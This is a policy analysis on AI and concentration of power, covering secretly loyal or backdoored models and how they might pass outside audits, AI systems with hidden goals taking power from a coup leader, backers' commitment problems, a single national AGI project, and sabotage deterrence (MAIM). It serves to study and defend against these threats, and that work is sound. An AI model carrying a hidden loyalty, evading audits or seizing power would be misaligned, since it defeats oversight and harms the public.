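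Dillingham and his co-authors propose an evaluator outside the executive branch. In one version of their argument, they suggest the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or a new body with similar independence. In the other, they suggest reviving Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment. The evaluator would have a legal right to test the models the government uses, including ordinary commercial versions, and would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public. Companies might welcome such an evaluator, since a developer could tell an official who asked for a hidden favour that the evaluator would find the favour.

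That reply would be convincing only if the tests were good enough. The proposal has other difficulties too:

- **Delay.** Congress moves slowly. Dillingham and his co-authors want non-profits to begin testing commercial models in the meantime, but outsiders who can only question a model have the kind of access that proved insufficient in the experiment.
- **Secret versions.** Tests of a commercial product say little about a version that a developer has altered for a classified network. The evaluator would need staff with security clearances, which the executive branch usually grants.
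- **Misuse of access.** FAI warns that the access an evaluator needs to check a model can also help it to influence the model. Congressional leaders could be tempted as well. Letting the evaluator read and test a copy without being able to change the original would reduce this risk, but a company might still adapt its models to please the evaluator.
- **Political capture.** If the president's party controls Congress, its leaders may not want to investigate. A fixed term for the evaluator's head and a right for the minority party to request tests would help.

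A test for loyalty could also become a test for agreement with the government. Banerjee and Aarne want the government to check models for ideological bias, but they concede that people disagree about what is neutral and that such checks are easy to politicise. A model that criticises a president more than his opponent may be biased, or the president may have done more that deserves criticism. Tests of conduct are easier to defend. For example, an evaluator could give a model matching evidence that two officials committed the same offence and see whether it reports only one of them.

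### How likely the threat is

None of these writers gives a probability. They disagree about whether states or company leaders are the more likely culprits, and about timing. Banerjee expects secret loyalties to become a serious risk "probably within a few years". But he thinks they are easier to defend against than AI systems that develop harmful goals by accident, because there are fewer suspects and punishment can deter them.

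Davidson wrote in January 2026 that outside tests could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) has since reported that research models with narrow loyalties passed some outside tests. Even so, Davidson believes secret loyalties could be truly catastrophic only in AI far more capable than the models of January 2026, roughly at the level of human experts in AI research.

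The main reason for doubt is that a secret loyalty has to be reliable to be useful. The principal must be confident that the model has learned to serve him and not something similar but dangerous. If developers cannot give models dependable goals, a conspirator probably cannot either. A cautious one might therefore not try, though a reckless one might accept a high risk of failure for a small chance of enormous power.

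There are no confirmed cases of a secret loyalty in a deployed frontier model. The closest is Grok 4, whose apparent loyalty was probably accidental. A well-made secret loyalty would be hard to detect, so the lack of confirmed cases is only modest evidence that none exists. The record on tampering in general is less reassuring, since Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher working alone planted a backdoor in DeepSeek's R1 model in 2025.

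The experts' agreement that the threat deserves attention is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them know one another and comment on one another's drafts. But developers have good reason to keep training records even without a precise estimate of the threat. The records would also help explain accidental biases and ordinary security breaches. A developer that starts keeping them only after a suspicion arises may be unable to reconstruct how it trained the models it already uses.

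## Judging whether backers can hold the favoured actor to its promises

A backer that helps someone gain control of powerful AI usually expects something in return, such as a share of the profits or a say in later decisions. The favoured actor promises this while it needs help, but has to deliver it later, when it may no longer need any. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem. A sincere promise does not solve it, because even an honest leader may change their mind once nobody can object.

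An assessor should estimate how reliable the promise is because this affects what the backer will do. A backer that expects betrayal may withdraw, which would protect everyone else at no public expense, but one that is too trusting may help create a power that no one, including the backer, can restrain.

### Why AI could make promises weaker

Rulers have often broken promises to their supporters, but supporters could keep demanding rewards while the ruler still needed them to command troops or collect taxes. Davidson and colleagues point out that a coup leader with advanced AI could later replace even the closest allies with loyal AI systems. A backer that has already handed over its money has even less to bargain with than those allies.

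The favoured actor might also lose the power to keep its promises. Davidson and colleagues consider a leader who stages a coup with AI systems that secretly have goals of their own. The coup might succeed for a while, until the systems took power themselves and left the leader unable to give the backer what it was promised.

If AI made the favoured actor enormously rich, it could easily pay its debts, which is a reason for more optimism. A promise of a fixed sum is therefore more believable than a promise of a fixed percentage, because the sum becomes easier to pay as the gains grow. But this does not help a backer that was promised a veto or a share of military power, because the favoured actor would lose some control by granting either, however rich it was.

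### How much trust a backer needs

Suppose a favoured actor cannot succeed alone, but a backer's support would give it a 30 per cent chance of success. Success is worth 100 units, of which the backer is promised 30. If the favoured actor succeeds but breaks its promise, the backer gets nothing and loses 50 units, perhaps because the favoured actor takes the backer's assets or dictates its policies. The backer also gives up 5 units to provide the support, whatever happens.

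Let q be the probability that the favoured actor keeps its promise. If the project succeeds, the backer can expect 30q − 50(1 − q), or 80q − 50. Support is worthwhile only if 0.3 × (80q − 50) is more than 5, so q must be above 5/6, or about 83 per cent. A backer that puts q at 70 per cent should expect to lose 3.2 units, even though it thinks the promise will probably be kept.

In general, with d for the increase in the chance of success, S for the promised share, L for the loss from betrayal and C for the cost of support, the backer needs:

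q > (L + C/d) / (S + L)

The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Lowest q at which support pays |
|---|---|
| None | 83 per cent |
| The promised share is 50 instead of 30 | 67 per cent |
| Betrayal costs 20 instead of 50 | 73 per cent |
| Support costs 1 instead of 5 | 67 per cent |
| Support adds 20 percentage points instead of 30 | 94 per cent |
| Support adds 10 percentage points instead of 30 | None, since even a certain promise would not cover the cost |

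A bigger promised share lowers the threshold that q must meet, but it also gives the favoured actor more to gain by cheating. A backer that receives an unusually generous offer should therefore reduce its estimate of q before comparing it with the lower threshold.

### What installed leaders did for their sponsors

No backer has put a favoured actor in control of AI powerful enough to test these promises. The closest evidence comes from states that helped foreign leaders or rebels to power. According to Salehyan's *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations*, a state that fights through rebels avoids some of the burdens of war but gives up some control over its own foreign policy.

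O'Rourke (2018), in *Covert Regime Change*, used declassified records and other sources to identify 64 covert and 6 overt American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. The American-backed side took power in 25 of the covert cases (39 per cent) and 4 of the overt ones. Covert attempts worked best where the United States already had friends and access, succeeding about 70 per cent of the time against governments allied with it but only 10 per cent against Soviet allies.

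O'Rourke then counted the militarised disputes between the two countries over the next ten years, which range from threats of force to actual fighting.

| What the United States had done | Chance of a dispute with it within ten years |
|---|---|
| Made no covert attempt | 5.2 per cent |
| Replaced the government covertly | 5.6 per cent |
| Tried covertly and failed | 50 per cent |

Successful operations did not bring much cooperation by other measures either. The new governments did not trade more with the United States. They were no more likely to vote with it at the United Nations, and fifteen and twenty years later they seemed less likely to do so.

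In *The Trump administration wants regime change in Iran* (2018), Downes and O'Rourke explain that an installed leader must answer to both the foreign sponsor and the people at home. The public pressures that led the old government to defy the sponsor also affect the new one. O'Rourke found that only leaders who still depended heavily on American aid to stay in office were willing to act as the sponsor wished. Obedience made them unpopular, and an assassination, revolution or coup removed roughly half of all the leaders installed in this way.

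An earlier study, *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (2016), by Downes and O'Rourke, compared pairs of states between 1816 and 2000. Hashimoto reviews its results in *Poisoned Chalice or Just Poison* (2017). Disputes between sponsor and target increased after the sponsor installed only a new leader, but decreased after it restored a former one. Hashimoto notes that the harmful effects were small, between 0.5 and 2 percentage points a year. He thinks the safest reading is that regime change had almost no effect on conflict between the two states. Even then, sponsors would not have gained the friendlier relations they wanted.

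Sponsors kept trying anyway. Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable 13-3*, a set of reviews of O'Rourke's book, note that the first eighteen covert attempts against Soviet-aligned rivals all failed. O'Rourke argues that secrecy lowers the chance of success moderately but the cost dramatically, so officials decide they might as well try. In the numerical example, cutting the cost of support from 5 to 1 likewise makes a backer more willing to try, because it then needs much less trust. An assessor should not assume that a bad bargain will deter a backer, especially one that can deny involvement.

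### What help in elections bought

Foreign help for candidates has a somewhat better record. Levin's *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* counted 117 American and Soviet or Russian interventions between 1946 and 2000, in about one of every nine competitive national elections for executive office. They ranged from secret campaign money to public threats to cut off aid. According to his summary for Oxford University Press, help raised the assisted side's share of the vote by about 3 per cent on average, and open help worked better than secret help.

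Candidates often promised policies in return for help. In *Will you still love me tomorrow* (2021), Levin used votes at the United Nations to test whether the winners kept their promises. Countries voted more like the United States after a successful American intervention, but only while the assisted leader remained in power. Preliminary evidence showed no such effect for Soviet or Russian help, so some sponsors may be better than others at getting what they were promised.

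These results probably differ from O'Rourke's partly because the sponsors helped different kinds of leader. A candidate who can win a competitive election already has support at home, and may want the same sponsor's help next time. Levin told the Ralph Bunche Institute that most interventions are "inside jobs", which foreign governments arrange with local politicians. Many of those politicians may have already agreed with the sponsor, in which case the votes reflect shared opinions more than kept promises.

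### Selection effects, and what applies to AI

Sponsors choose whom to help and whom to attack, which makes the effects of their interventions hard to measure. Suppose 30 per cent of hostile pairs of states would have a dispute within ten years with or without an intervention, compared with 5 per cent of all pairs. If a sponsor intervened only against states hostile to it, a researcher who compared those pairs with all pairs would find disputes six times as common and might wrongly blame the interventions.

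O'Rourke tried to correct for this by matching each American target with two similar countries that the United States had left alone. She still found that failed attempts were followed by more conflict and that successful ones had no clear effect. But she could match countries only on things she could measure, such as military strength, alliances and past disputes. Hashimoto says of the joint study that changes in leaders' beliefs and resolve could affect both the decision to intervene and the later conflict.

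Elections have a similar problem. Levin argues that great powers avoid hopeless candidates, while candidates who are sure of winning refuse help because accepting it has drawbacks. Interventions therefore cluster in close races, and his 3 per cent figure may not apply to other elections. The parties the United States backed in France, Italy and Japan were already ahead in the polls, so some apparent successes might have happened anyway. According to a review of Levin's later book for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, it is extremely difficult to separate the effect of foreign help from everything else that influences voters.

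| Historical finding | What may apply to AI | What may not |
|---|---|---|
| Installed leaders obeyed while they depended on aid | A developer that depends on a backer's chips or money has a similar reason to comply | AI could end the dependence within months |
| Pressure at home turned leaders against sponsors | Staff, customers and officials also put pressure on a developer | A leader who no longer needs these people can ignore them, and the backer too |
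| Failed secret attempts made enemies | A rival that discovers covert backing may retaliate | The 39 per cent success rate says nothing about the chance of winning an AI race |
| Assisted winners cooperated while in office | Backers can get cooperation from leaders who may need them again | A leader who controls powerful AI may never face another contest |

The finding about dependence is the most useful for an assessor because it concerns the favoured actor's incentives and does not rely on anything specific to the Cold War. It also suggests that the promise will be most reliable early on, when the stakes are lowest.

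### How Britain regained control of the East India Company

The East India Company shows both a broken promise and a partial recovery of control. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 with a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Later charters let it keep troops and make war. By the early nineteenth century it had roughly 200,000 soldiers and governed much of India.

The East India Company gained its most important legal right in 1765, when the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II let it collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa after it had defeated his forces and their allies. In return, the Company promised him 2.6 million rupees a year. It stopped paying within a decade, after he had moved to Delhi under the protection of a rival power, the Marathas. By then the Company had the revenue and the army, and he could not take either away. He had made the grant from a weak position, so he hardly chose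 freely, but a backer of an AI developer should fear the same outcome, in which the developer breaks its promises once it is too powerful for the backer to enforce them.

The British state did better because the Company kept needing its help. In 1767 the Company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year. By 1772 it was close to bankruptcy and asked for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and used the opportunity to pass the Regulating Act of 1773, which limited dividends and created a governor-general and a supreme court in Bengal.

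Ministers then took over the Company's powers one at a time:

- In 1784 a new Board of Control gained authority over its political and military decisions.
- In 1813 Parliament ended its monopoly on trade with India.
- In 1833 Parliament ended its remaining trade, including the tea trade with China.
- In 1858, after the great Indian rebellion, the Crown took over its territories and army.

The Company resisted. In 1783 its allies helped to defeat a bill that would have put it under commissioners chosen by Parliament, and King George III dismissed the ministers who had proposed it. But the Company's directors and shareholders lived in Britain, its charter came up for renewal every twenty years, and it relied on British loans and the Royal Navy. A state might have similar leverage over a developer whose executives, bank accounts and data centres are within its jurisdiction.

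Britain took 85 years from its first major law to regain control of the Company, while a developer might become independent of the state in a small fraction of that time. Regaining control also did not return power to Indians, who exchanged rule by a company for rule by a foreign state. An assessor should therefore ask both whether anyone could recover power from the developer and who would then hold it.

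### Joining the likely winner or opposing it

The first example assumed that the favoured actor would fail without the backer. But a weaker state or a small investor often faces a developer or government that may well win anyway. The state or investor can join the likely winner, which political scientists call bandwagoning, or help to stop it, which they call balancing.

Suppose the favoured actor has a 50 per cent chance of winning without intervention, and everyone outside its circle will lose 50 if it wins. Staying out has an expected value of −25. Joining or opposing the actor reduces the payoff by 5. A strong backer can raise or lower the actor's chance by 30 percentage points and would be promised 30 for joining, while a weak one can change it by only 3 points and would be promised 3.

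| Choice | Strong backer | Weak backer |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | −25 | −25 |
| Oppose | −15 | −28.5 |
| Join | 64q − 45 | 28.1q − 31.5 |
| Joining is the best choice if q is above | 47 per cent | 23 per cent |

Both thresholds are far below 83 per cent, because staying out is no longer safe. The weak backer joins mainly for protection, since its promised reward is tiny compared with the loss it hopes to avoid. It would lose by opposing the favoured actor alone.

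Ten weak backers could change this by acting together. If they jointly opposed the favoured actor and reduced its chance to 20 per cent, each would be at −15, much better than if all ten stayed out. But if nine opposed it, the tenth would be at −11.5 by doing nothing, so each has a reason to leave the work to the others. A coalition therefore needs a way to make its members contribute, such as an agreement that takes effect only when enough of them have signed.

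Backing the favoured actor is rational when the outcome is nearly settled, one more backer would hardly change it, and the winner will treat outsiders much worse than supporters. Opposing the actor makes more sense when the outcome is open, enough others will help, and the actor's promises are weak. Opposition can work only while the actor still needs chips, customers or allies that its opponents can withhold.

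Unlike most states, an investor can buy shares in several competing developers, as MGX has done, and profit whichever one leads. This protects it against backing the wrong company, but not against a winner that stops respecting shareholders' rights. A state can also spread its support, but it cannot give up its territory and leave if the winner turns hostile.

A forecast that one developer will win can help make itself true, because a developer can attract support by appearing certain to win, as the plotters in a military coup do. Before joining, a backer should check whether the developer's actual lead justifies that appearance. Financing a rival to oppose the developer raises the same problem, because the rival will also make promises that it may later be able to break.

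### What could make a promise enforceable

A backer cannot rely on a court to enforce a promise if the favoured actor may soon control the court, and it cannot take a secret bargain to court. It needs an arrangement in which breaking the promise would leave the favoured actor worse off than keeping it.

| Arrangement | Why the favoured actor would comply | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The backer keeps control of chips or energy | Its AI systems would stop or slow down after a break | It stockpiles chips, finds another supplier or seizes the site |
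| Shared custody, in which two parties must approve any use of the strongest model | It cannot use the model alone | Someone copies the model while it is running, or one party takes over the building |
| Staged support, with part of the reward due at each stage | It would lose the next instalment | It becomes powerful enough between instalments to do without the rest |
| AI systems built to carry out the agreement | It cannot easily order them to stop | The backer cannot tell whether they will really obey the agreement |

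A backer that controls chips or energy can hold the favoured actor to its promises only while a cut-off would harm the actor more than breaking them would save it. In the first example, breaking them would save the actor 30. If the harm from a cut-off started at 60 and fell by two-thirds each year as better algorithms reduced the compute the actor needed, it would drop below 30 in less than eight months. The harm would fall more slowly if strong rivals remained, because the actor would want every chip it could get to stay ahead. Competition therefore makes promises to a backer more reliable, as well as limiting the winner's power.

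Staged support gives the favoured actor no reason to keep its promises after the last instalment. If both sides know which instalment is the last, the backer will withhold it unless the actor delivers its side of the bargain first. The instalment before it then becomes the last one that can secure good behaviour. The same reasoning applies to that one, and the whole bargain can unravel. Leaving the end date open helps, as does requiring the actor to deliver what it promised before each stage. Neither helps much if AI takes over AI research and years' worth of progress happens between two quarterly instalments.

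Building the promise into AI systems is the most speculative arrangement, but it could last longest. Davidson and colleagues mention that AI might let states lock in treaties not to interfere with one another. In principle, a favoured actor could use the same technology to bind itself. The backer would have to be sure that nobody could later replace the systems and that they had no hidden loyalty to the favoured actor. Present tests cannot rule out such loyalty.

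A regulator should be careful about which promises it helps to enforce. If a developer and a backer plan to share power that neither should have, their distrust of each other protects everyone else. In the first example, a backer that put q at 70 per cent would expect to lose 3.2 units and should refuse, but if shared custody made the promise certain, it would expect to gain 4 and should accept. Two parties that each hold a key can restrain each other, but they can also agree to use the model against the public. At least one key should therefore belong to someone who has no stake in the bargain and answers to a court or a legislature.

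## Deciding whether to put a state's support behind a single AI project

A promise to share control of powerful AI is most reliable when at least two parties can refuse each other. A state that gathers its AI development into one project may leave nobody able to refuse. The state also stops being an outside backer and becomes a developer. Ways of organising AI development differ in who holds the weights and chips and who may release a model.

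| Choice | Who holds the weights | Who holds the compute | Who decides on deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several private developers | Each developer | Developers and their cloud suppliers | Each company, within the law |
| One favoured company | The company | The company and its suppliers, with state help | The company, though the state can bargain for a say |
| A merged national project | The state, or a contractor it supervises | The state | Officials, and ultimately the head of government |
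| A project shared among states | A common body, or several members that each hold a part | Sites in several countries | The members, by vote |

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats nationalisation as a continuum on which officials can control a model's release and use long before they formally seize the company. An assessor should therefore ask who can stop a deployment before asking who owns the company.

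### The case for one project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for an AI effort like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) opposes the idea. It describes a hypothetical desert compound where the government sends AI chips under the Defense Production Act.

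Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued earlier that year in his essays *Situational Awareness* that the government would have to take charge. He wrote that start-ups could not protect their model weights from foreign spies, and that a healthy lead would give the United States time to make superintelligence safe. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task.

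Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine these arguments in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. They accept that a single project's weights would probably be harder to steal, because there would be fewer security systems to break into and the government would give the project its best protection. The project would also have no domestic competitor to lose customers to, so its managers could delay a release for more testing.

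Merging the developers' compute could also lengthen the country's lead. With the exponents used earlier for the effect of compute on research, a project that combined four equal developers would work 1.4 to 2 times as fast as any one of them. If nobody abroad sped up in response and all the researchers stayed, the project could use some of the extra lead to pause at the most dangerous stage.

Finally, a public project would have a clearer line of authority. Voters can remove the government that appointed its director, and a legislature can question one director more easily than the heads of several companies. This argument is strong where elections and courts work well, but it is a weak answer to the danger that a head of state would use the project to avoid the next election.

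### The case against

A single project would lack two incentives that competing developers have, which are to expose one another's misconduct and to sell their best models before someone else does. Hadshar and Davidson also point out that a government has limited attention, since there is only one president. If the president dealt with one project instead of five, he and its leaders would work more closely together and check each other less.

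A single project would also be harder to audit. Davidson and colleagues expect that it would know far more than anyone else about creating and detecting secret loyalties. Outsiders could not check its models well, and its own audits would rely on AI systems that might be disloyal. The army and the civil service would also have only one AI supplier, so a hidden loyalty or a security flaw could affect every system they used.

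A single project would be a larger prize for anyone who wanted to capture it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government, if AI then improves fast enough. Suppose a conspirator has a 5 per cent chance of capturing any one project. With four independent projects, he has about a 19 per cent chance of capturing at least one, but any he had not captured could still oppose him. With one project, his chance falls to 5 per cent, but nobody of similar strength would be left to oppose him if he succeeded. Merging the projects therefore makes capture less likely but much more dangerous. Having four projects would offer less protection against a head of state who could put pressure on all of them at once.

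Rivals abroad might also respond. China could merge its own developers, perhaps faster than the United States, or try harder to steal the American project's model weights. Hadshar and Davidson mention that China could also slow an American project by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it politically harder to pause, even with a longer lead.

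### Which premises decide the question

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a single Western project would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. They call this very uncertain and say that anyone who is confident a merger would be good should not be. Their conclusion rests mainly on these premises:

| Premise | Their tentative view | What would favour a merger |
|---|---|---|
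| China's response | China would speed up too | China lacks the chips to keep pace |
| Racing among Western developers | Regulation could control the worst of it | Regulation fails |
| Security | The government could protect several developers | It can protect only one |
| Limits on a single project | No plan they have seen is strong enough | Someone designs limits that still bind a very powerful project |
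| Size of the other risks | Lower than many people think, with under 10 per cent for disaster from misaligned AI | Loss of control or the spread of dangerous models is much likelier |

To see how the premises combine, suppose a merger would cut the chance of losing control of AI from 10 per cent to 8 but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 3 per cent to 6. The merger would do more good than harm only if losing control is more than 1.5 times as bad as dictatorship. If China's response cancelled the two-point gain in safety, the merger would do more harm than good however bad each outcome is.

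The weakest part of Hadshar and Davidson's argument is its reliance on good government. Officials who cannot restrain a project of their own may not regulate five companies well either. Hadshar and Davidson admit that good versions of both arrangements depend on the same government's competence, and conclude that the difference between a good and a bad version matters more than the number of projects. A bill to merge developers should therefore specify how the project will work before legislators vote on whether to have one.

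Some supporters reply that a merger will happen anyway, so the state should make a good one early. Rising costs do not prove this. If a leading model cost $100 billion to train and the market was worth $250 billion, two developers could split the revenue and both make a profit, though three could not. (Price competition would shrink the revenue, so the real margin would have to be wider.)

A runaway leader is a more serious possibility, but Forethought suggests that regulators could require the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra chips. At the 13.5-fold yearly growth estimated earlier, the rule would let rivals stay within ten to eleven months of the leader at the ordinary pace of progress, though automated research might cover the same ground in only weeks.

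### Whether rivals would sabotage the project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that a national project would provoke an attack before it could succeed. A state with sole control of superintelligence might develop weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Either outcome would threaten rivals' survival, so they would disable the project first. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and claim that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which fear of retaliation deters nuclear powers from attacking, but under MAIM the sabotage comes before the harm.

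They expect rivals to escalate in stages:

1. Spies read the developer's messages and learn what it is training.
2. Hackers or recruited insiders secretly spoil the training data, the weights or the chips.
3. Open cyberattacks shut down data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centres.
5. The rival threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

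According to Hendrycks and colleagues, defending a data centre by building it deep underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it. They want states to accept this vulnerability and keep it stable by agreeing on what each stage of escalation means, placing data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. If they are right, a Manhattan Project for AI would defeat its own purpose, because satellites could see the site and the project's stated aim would be the one that rivals fear most.

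The most basic difficulty is detecting a rival's bid for dominance. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm, as American officials apparently did before DeepSeek released R1. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of making a real bid in any year. If spies detect 80 per cent of real bids and raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of other years, about seven alarms in ten will be false. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that states may refuse to open classified programmes to inspectors. But he also notes that so few researchers can advance the frontier that others might notice if a government recruited them for secret work.

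Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to this and other criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, though of the three people who proposed MAIM, only Hendrycks took part. They agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence for this and think MAIM's inspections would help. The reply is fair but incomplete, because a state that has prepared its sabotage and announced when it will use it may act on a doubtful alarm that it would otherwise have investigated.

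The threat may also fail to deter. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), an evaluation of MAIM for the research organisation RAND, objects that a state which stops its project loses as much as one whose project is sabotaged (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja). If so, the state may as well continue. Suppose success is worth 100 units, stopping or being sabotaged is worth nothing, and the chance of sabotage is 80 per cent. Continuing is then worth 20 units on average, so the state will stop only if continuing would harm it by more than 20 units in other ways.

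Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that continued would have to protect its data centres, which would reveal its intentions. They regard sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total power. They add that even a state that refused to stop might choose less dangerous methods if rivals tied their threats to fully automated AI research. Critics such as Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, say that deterrence needs a clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague lines can work too. They cite American generals' hints of a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and say that nobody has tested exactly where that line is.

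The objection about timing is harder to answer. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that fully automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years. Even a few months is little time to notice the change, agree on what it means and decide to attack another nuclear power.

Sabotage would also have to come before training finished. Barnett explains that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few, and that no state can prove it has deleted every copy. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed for training, which leaves less to sabotage. He cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. A model that needs 100,000 chips to train today would need about 11,000 after two years at the slower rate, and 28 at the faster one.

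MAIM is therefore more convincing as a warning than as a plan. Rivals would have a motive to attack a national project and could probably damage it, which is reason enough for a state to count an attack among the risks. Relying on sabotage to stop someone else's project would be much riskier. Two RAND essays propose less aggressive ways to stay safe. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry more resilient. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds mutual restraint and assurance.

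### Projects shared among states

A shared project could reduce the danger that one country dominates the rest. Some proposals model it on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, and a country that leads in AI would be unlikely to accept that rule. Hendrycks and colleagues report that policymakers have been less interested in a CERN for AI than in an American Manhattan Project for AI.

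Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests Intelsat as a better match, because AGI would be mainly a commercial technology. Intelsat was an international organisation that the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and European countries set up in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Votes depended on each country's use of the network. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 per cent under the interim agreement. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so some European countries had to agree. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that share, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them.

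Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this design. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. Votes would follow equity:

| Holder | Share of equity |
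|---|---|
| United States | 52 per cent |
| The other eight founding members together | 15 per cent |
| All countries in good standing | 10 per cent |
| Later buyers, including companies, which get no votes | 23 per cent |

The United States could win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what limits to put on its loyalties, would need two-thirds of the vote. If every share carried a vote, the United States and all the other founders would together have 67 per cent, barely enough to pass one.

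But companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and officials counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 per cent, and could make major decisions alone. The same would be true at the start, before anyone had bought the shares on offer. The proposal's summary prevents this by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine), but its draft treaty omits that rule, and anyone who adopts the design should restore it.

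Votes would matter little if the United States could seize the project. The proposal would therefore put half the compute in other founding countries, give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches, and split the encrypted weights so that six founders had to agree before anyone could use them. These measures would make a seizure harder, but they would help less once the weights were unlocked and running in an American data centre, unless the kill switches still worked.

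Intelsat's members renegotiated their agreement, and from 1973 the American vote could not exceed 40 per cent. The United States had reason to accept this because a global network needed ground stations in other countries. The AGI proposal also promises a new agreement, within five years of AGI or by 2045. This raises the commitment problem again, because the strongest member may no longer need the others by then. The smaller members should therefore get their permanent rights before the project succeeds.

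Forethought tentatively calls an international project the best feasible option, whereas Hadshar and Davidson had earlier leaned against centralising Western development. Both publications are rough notes. Forethought also worries about slow decisions and concentrated power, so the disagreement is mostly about how well shared control would work. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* describes an alternative to merging developers, in which investors from many countries buy shares in private developers under government rules. This would spread the profits widely but might not spread control.

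### Conditions for any centralised project

Davidson and colleagues would avoid a single project unless it was necessary to reduce other risks. If a state went ahead, they would impose four conditions:

- The state should centralise as little as possible. It should prefer a partnership with companies to nationalisation, and let several organisations sell access to the project's models.
- Several public bodies should oversee the project, including legislative committees and courts, and ideally allied governments.
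- Formal rules should require the AI systems to follow the law, forbid their use for one person's or party's political gain, and give several parties access to the strongest capabilities.
- No single official should have too much power. The legislature might have to approve senior appointments and dismissals, and the most serious decisions might need several signatures.

Hadshar and Davidson describe an extreme version of limited centralisation. The project would do only the safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them.

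They also ask what would stop a project from ignoring such rules once it was powerful. The best safeguard is to give other parties things that the project cannot easily take back. A company that already holds a recent model can keep working if the project cuts it off, while a committee that depends on the project for information cannot. For each of the four conditions, an assessor should ask what would happen if the project's director refused to comply.

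### What governments had done by late 2026

The United States became more involved with its leading developers without merging them. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful models report safety tests and large computing clusters. President Trump's order of June 2026 rejected licensing and set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to a model for 30 days before release. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now think officials expect this access, so the system may be less voluntary than it looks. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence.

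At about the same time, the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because it believed users could bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the problem was limited. According to public reports, Amazon's cloud business had alerted officials. Since Amazon also backs Anthropic, the episode suggests that a backer may be able to delay a release by going to the government, even if its contract gives it no say.

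Other US steps suggested that a single project was less likely. The reported national champions plan would support many companies, and the Pentagon excluded Anthropic rather than trying to absorb it. China has more power than the United States to compel its developers, and it has steered them through procurement, registration rules and access to compute. Taking them over could drive away the researchers and entrepreneurs China needs, and a 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private companies in its economy.

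The Cairo Review predicts that Washington will continue in stages, from reporting rules to requiring permission for some training runs, and then to secure facilities and government priority for chips. A dangerous new capability, heavy military dependence or a Chinese breakthrough could speed this up. An order that sent scarce chips to one developer, or required official approval for its releases, would be a larger step towards a single project than buying a few per cent of its shares.

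## Choosing legal limits on backers and on the developers they favour

A state that leaves AI development to several organisations can still limit how backers help them. No single law covers outside backing, so an assessor has to find the law that applies to the particular tie between backer and developer and check who may use it.

| Kind of backing | Who can act | What they must show | Strongest usual remedy | Time |
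|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's stake or partnership | Competition authorities | More influence or control, then harm to competition | Blocking or undoing the deal | 40 working days for a first British decision |
| An exclusive contract or refusal to supply | Competition authorities and injured rivals | Harm to competition | A ban on the conduct, fines or damages | Often years |
| A foreign state's investment | A government screening body | A risk to national security | A forced sale | Up to about 120 days in the United States |
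| A government contract | A losing bidder | A breach of the purchasing rules | A new competition | Up to 100 days for an American bid protest |
| A state shareholding | The legislature | Nothing, but it needs the votes | A law that forbids or limits the stake | Months or years |
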